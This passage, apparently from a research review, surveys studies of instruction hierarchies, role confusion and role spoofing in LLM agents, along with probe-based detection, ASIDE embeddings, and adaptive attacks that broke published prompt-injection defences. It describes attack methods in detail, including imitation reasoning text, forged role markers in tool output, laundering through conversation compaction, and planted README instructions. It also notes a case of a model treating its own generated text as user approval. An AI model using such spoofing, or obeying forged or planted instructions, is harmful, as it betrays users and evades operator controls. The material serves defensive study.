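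On that definition, the invoice request does conflict with a request for a summary. But the model now has to judge how far the employee's request extends, and IH-Challenge avoids such judgements by design. A short program can check whether a reply contains "kiwi", but it could not easily check whether an action went beyond what someone meant. The reward in the conflict tasks depends on whether the reply keeps an explicit rule, so it would not penalise a model that kept the rule but also did something extra because of a request in a tool result.

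The trained model nevertheless seems to have learned more than the literal rule. In one test, a tool result contains an instruction to print a phrase about access. The original model prints the phrase, while the trained model ignores the instruction and reports the user's next appointment, although it could have done both. GPT-5-Mini had already gone through OpenAI's ordinary training, which may partly explain this behaviour.

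*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested authority more directly. In the first part, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the second, the user's request is harmless, but a tool result contains an extra instruction. The model fails if that instruction changes its reply or actions, even if it also completes the user's task. Across 32 model configurations, average compliance was 84.6% in the first part and 69.6% in the second. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and a good score on the first part did not guarantee a good score on the second.

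The two parts test partly different requirements, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure authority alone. The breakdown is somewhat reassuring for the office case, because models resisted instructions to disclose information or use tools without permission better than they resisted instructions that changed the language or facts of a reply. A warning about tool output in the system message helped some models but not others.

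### Social status and position

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim against role labels. It tested six models on simple tasks with two incompatible requirements, such as that a blog post have at least ten sentences and that it have fewer than five. One requirement was in the system message, and the other was in the user message with the task. The 1,200 tests combined 100 tasks, six pairs of requirements and both ways of assigning each pair to the two messages.

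When given a single requirement, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When given two, they followed the one in the system message far less often, with averages ranging from 9.6% for Qwen 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Adding a sentence that told the model to always follow the system requirement helped in most cases but did not make any model reliable. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) also tried fine-tuning in an extended version of the paper, again with modest gains.

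They then removed the roles and put both requirements into one user message, attributing one to a source with higher social status than the other. The pairs of sources were a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, and 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the higher-status source's requirement, excluding replies that met neither.

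| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies, which models absorb from ordinary text, influence them more than system and user roles do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The social tests varied both the order of the requirements and their status, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Qwen scored barely above that for the executive, at 54.0%. Claude scored well below 50% for both the executive and *Nature*, so it followed the lower-status requirement more often. Only the appeal to a majority swayed all three models in the expected direction.

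The comparison with roles is also indirect, because no test put a chief executive's instruction in a user message in conflict with a system message. The system requirement always came first, and the conflicting one came later, next to the task. A model that simply followed the later instruction would score badly on roles and near 50% on status, even if neither affected its choice.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these influences by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They ran 14 open models, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, and collected almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, the advantage of coming first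 shrank by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the models often followed the later message.

When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted at all. This suggests that the weakness Geng and colleagues measured comes partly from the position of instructions, and that training can counter it.

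Laddha and colleagues also compared two ways of giving a model the same policy in tasks where it had to call a tool or write a file. The policy came first, either in the system message or in a user message with a text label naming the operator as its source. The system message did worse in every model and setting, by 6 to 49 points. At least in these models, the label carried more weight than the role designed to show where an instruction comes from, even though an outsider can write such a label too.

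### Long conversations

Kariyappa and Suh looked at what happens when the higher-ranked instruction is far back in the conversation, as it often is when an agent has been working for a while. They placed 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a later user message that conflicted with it. When a model broke the hierarchy, they used its written reasoning to locate the first step that had gone wrong:

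- Identification: the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- Resolution: the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but picks the wrong one.
- Realisation: the reasoning picks the right one, but the reply breaks it anyway.

Failures generally increased with the distance between conflicting messages, though the cause depended on the model. On formatting rules, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 failed mostly at resolution when the messages were adjacent and mostly at identification when they were far apart. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realisation. In one such case, the system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The ban appeared in the model's reasoning, but its pseudocode still included the code. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so these categories show only where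 the visible text went wrong.

The steepest decline came in a small experiment with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The system message required answers in English, and the last user message asked for French. The model stayed in English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, and never after eight. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, regardless of the number of intervening exchanges.

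Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors from the model itself. One checks the incoming messages for conflicts while the model drafts its reply, and the other reviews the finished draft. The second monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The gains were smaller against an attacker that kept revising its messages. On GPT-5.3, the first monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the second by 30%. In almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, the first monitor had warned the model about the conflict, but the model complied with the attacker anyway.

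Both monitors look for conflicts with higher-ranked instructions. Whether they would stop the supplier's request depends on whether the model counts an action not included in those instructions as a conflict.

### Hierarchies with many levels

Four roles are too few for many organisations. An assistant might need to rank the finance director above the employee's manager, and both above a supplier, even though emails from all three reach it as tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed attaching a numbered privilege tag to each instruction, so that a single message can contain instructions of different ranks.

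The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. In the coding tasks, for example, a model has to write a working program while following the highest-ranked of several incompatible style rules. Nobody disguises the conflicts or tries to deceive the model. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels.

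A single wrong choice fails the whole task, and a coding task has six winning style rules on average, so a model could score 42.7% and still resolve most individual conflicts correctly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least about 80% was achievable. When they added levels and conflicts but kept the number of winning rules constant, accuracy still fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and hardest versions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% to 60.9%, then levelled off.

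Models also reacted to details that should have made no difference. Changing the notation from ranks, where 1 is highest, to scores, where the largest number wins, lowered the results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks by about 8 points. Small changes to the scores that kept their order reversed the outcome in 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks. Ordinary code that compared the numbers would have given the same answer every time. Laddha and colleagues found that none of the 14 models they tested reliably obeyed numbered priorities, even with only two levels.

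The models in these results had no special training in handling many levels of instruction priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training models on five levels that gives more weight to more serious violations. It reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels.

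Adding more levels ranks instructions more finely, but it doesn't settle whether a source has the authority to give instructions at all. Under the benchmark's general instruction, the model should follow as many instructions as possible and use the tags only when some of them conflict. If the supplier's request had the lowest of 12 ranks and nothing contradicted it, the model would still be expected to send the invoices.

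### Labels taken as given

All of this research assumes that the label on a text matches its true source. OpenAI's Model Spec defines a message's role as specifying where the message came from. In IH-Challenge, the attacker's message always goes into a lower-ranked slot. Kariyappa and Suh pair each message with a privilege level before their analysis, and StruQ relies on a front end where the data is already identified.

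Zhang and colleagues are the most explicit about assuming that a trusted party, such as the harness applying the developer's rules, supplies the privilege values. They leave the assignment of those values to future work and warn that an attacker could attach a high-privilege tag to a malicious instruction.

IH-Challenge includes a test close to this problem, in which the attacker writes a fake system message inside a lower-ranked message. The trained model resisted this impersonation much better than the original model. But the outer message still had the correct role, so a model could pass by relying on that role and ignoring the imitation. When the harness itself assigns the wrong role, as happened with the tasks that coding agents delegated to subagents, the model has no correct role to rely on.

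He et al. point out that ordinary training data, like hierarchy training, teaches models to trust role labels. Most of that data consists of conversations divided into roles, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system message. A model trained on these conversations learns to trust the system role from examples in which the label was accurate.

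## Whether models can tell which role a text came from

A capability protects a file only if nobody can forge it, and role markers also seem to be unforgeable. The supplier can type the characters of a marker into an email, but the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, should split them into several ordinary tokens. Only the chat template can insert the special token that opens a real message. For example, a reasoning tag typed into Claude may reach the model as three separate tokens (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*).

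The supplier can therefore imitate the start of a message from the employee but cannot produce a real one. This protects the employee only if the surrounding software keeps the two distinct and the model responds to them differently.

### Special tokens and their imitations

The first condition sometimes fails. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) examines an attacker who controls only the text of one tool result. Under the default tokenizer settings in its tests, markers typed by the attacker became real special tokens. The defender could prevent this by changing the call to the tokenizer, but the text would look the same in every log either way.

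A harness can also discard the special tokens. Coding agents shorten long conversations by asking a model to summarise them, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that some popular harnesses first flatten the conversation into plain text, with each speaker's role written as an ordinary label. These harnesses do not alter copies of those labels inside tool output, so a web page can contain a label identical to the user's, and the summarising model cannot recover the true source. Four other harnesses kept each message's role as separate data, and none of them moved untrusted content into the user role.

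Programmers can repair both faults in ordinary code. The second condition is harder to meet because nothing outside the model checks a role marker before the model acts on the text, whereas an operating system checks a capability before it opens a file. A real marker and an imitation are different tokens, but the difference has no effect unless the model has learned to rely on it.

### Role probes

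Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text internally. They built classifiers called role probes in four steps:

1. They took passages of web text that were not part of any conversation.
2. They wrapped each passage in the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.
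3. They ran a model on every version and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.
4. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each role, to predict which tags surrounded a token.

The passages were identical across roles, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with activations hₜ, its output for the reasoning role is

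P(reasoning | hₜ)

or the probability that the token came from text tagged as reasoning. The probes give similar scores for the other roles.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% again and had a user score of 2%.

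A probe trained only on the effect of tags responded to writing style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in the same way, and that it goes by style when the tag and style conflict. They call the resulting mistake role confusion.

The office assistant has a different mismatch, where text that sounds like a user's request arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues tested this with 200 real conversations on each of four open models. When they put the users' text inside tool tags, its average user score was still between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%.

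### Role confusion and successful attacks

To test whether these scores matter for behaviour, Ye and colleagues devised an attack that adds text in the style of a model's own reasoning to a user message or tool output. On a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all ordinary attacks. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a secret file. The instruction alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on every other model. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

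The style of the imitation reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but when another model rewrote the imitation in ordinary prose and kept its argument, the success rate on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. The imitation's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the target model's genuine reasoning.

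Ye and colleagues found a similar relationship in ordinary prompt injections. They wrote 212 variations of the text around a single command, many making different claims about where the command came from, and scored each by how strongly the probe classed the command as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The probes computed these scores before the model generated anything.

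The rewriting experiment is fairly good evidence that style causes the attack to work. It is weaker evidence that style works only through role confusion, because rewriting may also change how persuasive or unusual the text is to the model. The 2%-to-70% result is a correlation across differently worded attacks, although it persisted when Ye and colleagues accounted for the role stated in each variation.

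A role probe also measures only one pattern of activations for each role, so it could miss information about the real tag that is present in another form. Most models in the web page test ignored the ordinary instruction. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, meaning that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without recognising that the text came from a tool.

*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) provides some evidence against this simple explanation. It separated injections that an agent had retrieved from those it never received. When retrieved injections failed, agents usually ignored them without flagging or rejecting them. A model that recognised a known attack might mention it more often, though a model can also ignore text because it is irrelevant to the task. The success rate also varied with where the injection appeared in the agent's environment. All of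 these injections were in outside content, so models seem to trust some kinds of outside content more than others.

The probes also help explain why system instructions have less effect in long contexts. Ye and colleagues found that the system score fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the context, and that inserting real system tags did not change this. The model may therefore not represent a developer's rule far into the context as a system instruction, even if the rule is correctly labeled.

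According to Ye and colleagues, leading closed models mostly resisted the imitation reasoning by June 2026, apparently by treating text as suspect when it did not sound like their own thinking. The drawback is that a model that does this may treat its own reasoning the same way. Ye and colleagues add that role confusion can arise without an attacker. Claude has sometimes generated text that sounds like a user's command and later treated it as a real one. An agent that does this could give itself the approval its user was supposed to give.

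### Content cues and structural cues

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models can use structural cues, such as the markers around a message, as well as content cues, such as its style and meaning. Role spoofing, their term for impersonating the user, can exploit both by combining text that sounds like a user with imitations of the markers that open and close messages.

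Edelman and colleagues began by showing that the correct method is not too hard for a model to learn. The model only needs to find the latest real opening marker before a piece of text and read the role name that follows it. They proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this with two layers, far fewer than any modern model has.

Their construction also explains why training may fail to produce the correct method. The first layer notes whether each token comes directly after an opening marker. The second layer scores every earlier position *j* and reads the role from the one with the highest score:

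scoreⱼ = κj + β(nⱼ + sⱼ + ηfⱼ)

Here nⱼ is 1 if the token is the name of the user or tool role, sⱼ is 1 if it follows a real opening marker, and fⱼ is 1 if it follows an imitation. Each is otherwise 0. The large weight β makes the layer select role names that follow a marker, and the small weight κ makes it select the latest of these. η determines how much imitations count.

If η is 0, the layer always identifies the true role. If η is 1, an imitation in the supplier's email can override the real marker before it. But in a conversation with no imitations, fⱼ is 0 everywhere and η doesn't affect the result, so training on such conversations doesn't push η toward 0. With other weights, the same small transformer predicts the role from how common each word is in user messages and tool output instead of from markers, which also works well on normal conversations.

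To find out which cues models use, Edelman and colleagues gave them a conversation and asked whether a particular snippet came from a tool. In one version, the words suggested the wrong role and there were no imitation markers. In another, there were imitation markers, and the words were random web text that suggested no role. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about the first version but failed on the second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the first. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are a rough guide to each model's behavior.

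### Training against one cue

A developer could respond by training a model on examples of misleading text. Edelman and colleagues tried this with a small transformer and artificial conversations. After ordinary training, the model judged roles mainly by content. After further training to resist misleading content, it switched to structural cues but did not learn to tell real markers from imitations, so imitation markers began to mislead it, which they had not done before.

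Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger open model, showed a similar gap. The researchers trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on attacks left out of training. The table shows how often each copy identified the source correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
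| Misleading content only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked almost perfectly on its own target and hardly at all on the other. Combining them would presumably work on both targets, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist every attack in their study. But they worry that a model could learn these additional cases without learning the correct method, which would leave it open to some third kind of imitation.

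Instruction-hierarchy training does not close this gap, because a model that mistakes tool output for a user message will obey it as one.

### Comparing a forged request with a real one

Edelman and colleagues measured role spoofing in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents use simulated tools such as email and calendars. Some of its attack tasks are plainly malicious, and a model may refuse them no matter who asks, so the researchers also had the real user request the same tasks. The ratio in the table is the success rate of the forged request divided by that of the real one.

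| Model | Forged request in tool output | Real user's request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

A ratio near 100% means that the model was about as likely to carry out the forged request as a real one. Opus 5's ratio is slightly above 100%, but the difference is within the margin of error. The ratio measures how well an attacker can gain the user's instruction privilege, while the forged-request column gives how often the attack succeeds.

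In a second set of tests, Edelman and colleagues drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so most of the forged requests were ones a user might ordinarily make. They included forwarding an email and, in a more sensitive case, paying an invoice into an outside account. The forged requests succeeded at least 98% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A forged request for the office assistant's invoices would be similar, because employees do ask for old invoices to be sent to suppliers.

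### Why forged roles failed in coding agents

These figures seem to contradict the August 2026 tests on coding agents by He and colleagues. Before promoting any text, they left it in tool output but formatted it as a user message. This achieved 3 of 13 objectives on Gemini CLI and none on the other five harnesses. Imitation reasoning achieved 4 on Gemini CLI and none elsewhere. They concluded that such forgeries often made an attack easier to recognise, and the Kimi agent named the imitation markers as the method of attack.

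The tasks differed greatly in how harmful they looked. The objectives used by He and colleagues were openly harmful, and the agent could read the code. AgentDojo has a range of tasks, and the invented office tasks are mostly routine. A forged label can make a routine request look normal, but it may only draw attention to a request that already looks dangerous.

The two studies also measured success differently. He and colleagues counted an objective as achieved if any of up to ten attempts worked, and they did not test how often each agent would comply if its user asked directly. Their zero for Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore better compared with the 22.0% of forged requests that succeeded than with the 63.1% in the table. This explains only part of the gap, because ten independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, would achieve an objective about 92% of the time.

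A general reluctance to do harm can't explain all of it either, because nearly all of the same tasks succeeded when subagents received them as real user messages. However, the subagents also had less surrounding evidence.

The attackers also had different control over the text. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result, and their forgery imitated a longer stretch of conversation. In the study by He and colleagues, the forged user message was in a README file that the agent read with its ordinary tools. Tools can also escape characters, which means rewriting those that could be mistaken for formatting, but this was not a dependable defence. With AgentDojo's default output format, which escapes characters, the forged request still succeeded 86.6% as often as a real one on GPT-5.4, but the attack did not work on Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched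 to JSON, another common format, and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports results between these extremes. It tested an instruction planted at the beginning, middle or end of a README file in ten code repositories. Agents followed the plain instruction 8%, 4% and 2% of the time, respectively, and 6%, 7% and 20% of the time when imitation markers surrounded it. In its written reasoning, an agent described the planted text as system instructions. The markers made a large difference at the end of the file and little or none elsewhere, so a test of only one position could easily miss the effect.

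*Same Bytes, Different Authority* also found imitations less effective than real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this result and attribute their own higher success rates to implementing the attack correctly. Two models appear in both main studies, and which one was more vulnerable to forged roles varied by test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.8 in He and colleagues' tests and in AgentDojo, but less vulnerable in Edelman and colleagues' second set of tests. The combined evidence suggests that a forged role can give a plausible request almost as much influence as a real user message, but does not reliably make a model comply with an obviously harmful one. None of these tests covers models released since October 2026.

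### Using probes to detect spoofing

The software that runs a model inserts the role markers, so it can always identify the true role of each message. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect spoofing. If a probe finds that the model is treating part of a tool result as user text, ordinary software can compare that role with the true one and raise an alarm.

They first tried asking the model itself who had sent each part of the conversation. This detected every standard attack on the two open models they tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But it takes a lot of extra computation, and an attacker can tell the model how to answer. When attacks included such an instruction, the method detected almost none of them on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

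They then trained linear probes to predict whether a token came from a tool. The training conversations combined realistic markers with random tokens, so the probes could not learn from writing style. On new attacks, the probes detected more than 99% of the messages that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on the clean conversations. The probes also caught the attacks that had defeated self-reporting.

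These probes outperformed others that Edelman and colleagues had trained directly on examples of injections. They also outperformed the best of more than 100 probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, which used single messages instead of conversations. That comparison is a reason for some caution about the earlier probe scores, which Ye and colleagues had intended for studying models and had not tested for detecting injections.

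This kind of detection partly avoids the problem of relying on the model's judgement, because a fixed program compares the probe's result with a label the attacker cannot change. But the probe still depends on the model's activations, and the tests used a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who could repeatedly test text against the probe might find some that misleads the model without triggering the probe. Installing such a probe requires access to the activations, which most developers who use a closed model over the internet do not have. Anthropic has that access to its own models, and Edelman and colleagues report that the company used linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

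The probes detect only role spoofing. In the office example, the supplier's honest request for old invoices is written the way a supplier would write it, and the assistant may correctly treat it as part of an email. If the assistant sends the invoices anyway, the probes won't detect a problem, because it hasn't mistaken one role for another.

### Adding the role to every token

A role marker appears only at the start of a message, so the model has to connect it with text that may be thousands of tokens later. Several researchers have instead tried to make the role part of every token's internal representation. An outsider who writes an email can choose its words but not how the model's software represents them.

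A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Ordinarily, the word "send" has the same embedding in the employee's request and in the supplier's email. Role embeddings add another list of numbers that depends on the role. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with values the model learns in training.

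Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. Instructions keep their usual embeddings. For data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation keeps the information about the word, adds no new parameters to learn, and marks every data token from the first layer onward. The model needs some further training to use the difference.

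To test this, Zverev and colleagues measured instruction-data separation with the SEP score. The test has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. The tester runs the model on two versions of each pair, one with an unrelated instruction added to the original instruction and one with it added to the data. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the first version and ignores it in the second, so a model that ignores it in both does not get a high score. Later researchers have made the test harder. *SecOPD* (2026) uses it with six fixed kinds of attack, including some that imitate the end of a completed reply.

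ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six open models, compared with versions that marked instructions and data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. Although the training data contained no attacks, ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of injections in text from 14.7% to 4.9% and in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On two collections of attacks from the research on structured queries, the success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The models remained about as useful for ordinary tasks.

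Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation was responsible. In a model trained with ASIDE, they gave the injected text the embeddings normally used for instructions and left everything else the same. The model followed the injections almost twice as often, which is direct evidence that the rotation affected its behaviour. However, some injections succeeded even with the rotation in place, so a model can receive the correct signal about a text's role and still obey the text.

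Instructional Segment Embedding did much worse than ASIDE in the same tests, with almost no average improvement over the special-token version on indirect injections. Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish instructions from data. With both methods, the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the start of the network. In later layers, accuracy fell to roughly the ordinary model's level with segment embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. The distinction between instructions and data can therefore weaken before the model produces its output, even when the input marks it clearly.

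Two other approaches change how the model receives a sequence. One leaves gaps in the numbering of token positions to make the break between messages easier to detect. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes the other, which puts each role in a separate stream of tokens. The model reads from all the input streams at every step, and the streams can still influence each other.

| Approach | What researchers have tested |
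|---|---|
| Role embeddings, including Instructional Segment Embedding | Resistance to prompt injection, but not to imitation special tokens in the original studies |
| ASIDE | SEP and injection benchmarks on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, with one instruction and one reply |
| Positional gaps | Resistance to prompt injection, but not to imitation special tokens |
| Separate streams | Resistance to prompt injection, but not to imitation special tokens |

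Edelman and colleagues point out that tests on imitation special tokens are missing. These tests matter because an approach could reduce a model's reliance on content without stopping it from relying on false structure, as happened when the team trained Qwen. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges, whereas an agent works through many messages and tool calls, and its main instructions may be far back in the context. They also used small models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies use in agents.

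*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can prevent every prompt injection if instructions and data share embeddings and nothing enforces a separation between them. Part of the proof is that such a model cannot reliably recover where text came from. This is compatible with Edelman and colleagues' two-layer transformer, which can recover the role because special tokens never occur in outside text. But the proof also relies on untrusted text entering the computation that controls the model's behaviour, which can happen even when the model can identify the source.

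All of these designs need software to label which tokens are instructions. Zverev and colleagues assume that the system's design determines these labels, for example by always marking external files as data. That works when the harness first fetches the supplier's email. But if the assistant then passes the request to a subagent and the harness delivers it as a user message, ASIDE would leave its tokens unrotated, so the subagent would represent the supplier's words as instructions.

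## Whether a model can enforce least privilege on itself

Even a model that always knew who wrote each line of its context would still have to decide what to do about it. Many developers leave this decision to the model. For example, the office assistant's company might give it a credential for all of the employee's mail and add a developer message telling it to use only what each task needs. The company would then rely on the model to enforce least privilege on itself.

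### The reference monitor test

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what a system needs to enforce an access rule. His reference monitor is a check between programs and the resources they use. Every access must go through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A monitor can meet these requirements and still apply a bad rule, such as Tymshare's home files license.

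A language model writes its own tool calls, so it is not a separate check on them. Other calls bypass the model, as when a subagent in He and colleagues' tests started a server program that the main agent had refused to start.

A model's decision depends on both its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context. Outsiders usually can't change the weights, but the supplier writes part of the context. An operating system also reads input from strangers, such as file names, but its code fixes in advance what a file name can do. Nobody can list in the same way all the effects that a paragraph of text might have on a model.

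The model fails the verification requirement most clearly. It has billions of weights, and no specification defines which texts should lead to which actions, so testers can only sample its behaviour.

Training therefore gives a model a tendency, which testers measure as a rate, whereas a reference monitor is supposed to give a guarantee that covers every input an attacker could write, including those nobody has tried. Even a perfect test score doesn't provide that guarantee. The Decoder reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, running in Anthropic's own software, failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would face, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence, and attackers don't choose their texts at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly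 cautions that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A disposition can still be strong enough to be useful. Researchers have measured how well models refuse to act for outsiders who try to deceive them, and how well they choose the narrowest tool that can do the task without such deception.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

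Many defences against prompt injection stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that these tests were too easy because designers had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose searches with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether an attacker could break a defence, not how much computation it would take.

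In the automated attacks, a program writes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning also improves the model that writes the candidates. More than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

The table gives the results for the ten defences that address prompt injection.

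| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on structured queries | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injected instructions, in a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
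| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

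AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The other two defences, which mainly target jailbreaks, failed at least 96% of the time. People and the automated search both attempted a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each.

These results show that the defences could be broken, but give little indication of how long an ordinary criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They make one exception to their pessimism, for training that searches for new attacks as it proceeds. In image recognition, this gave meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's IH-Challenge trains models in roughly this way, and its human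 testers still found attacks that worked.

### Attack rates in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has two sets of prompt injection results that give very different impressions of the model.

One set comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked across several models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% with fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

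Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests sent 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they would for real users. This seems to have made little difference, since attacks succeeded about equally often against both models.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. When Opus 5 came out, its attack success rate with fifteen attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. In the later card it is 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Some testing conditions also changed, but the new attacks are the likelier explanation for the increase.

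For the other set, Gray Swan used Shade, an attack system that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic ran each model with and without probes, which inspect tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on.

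| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

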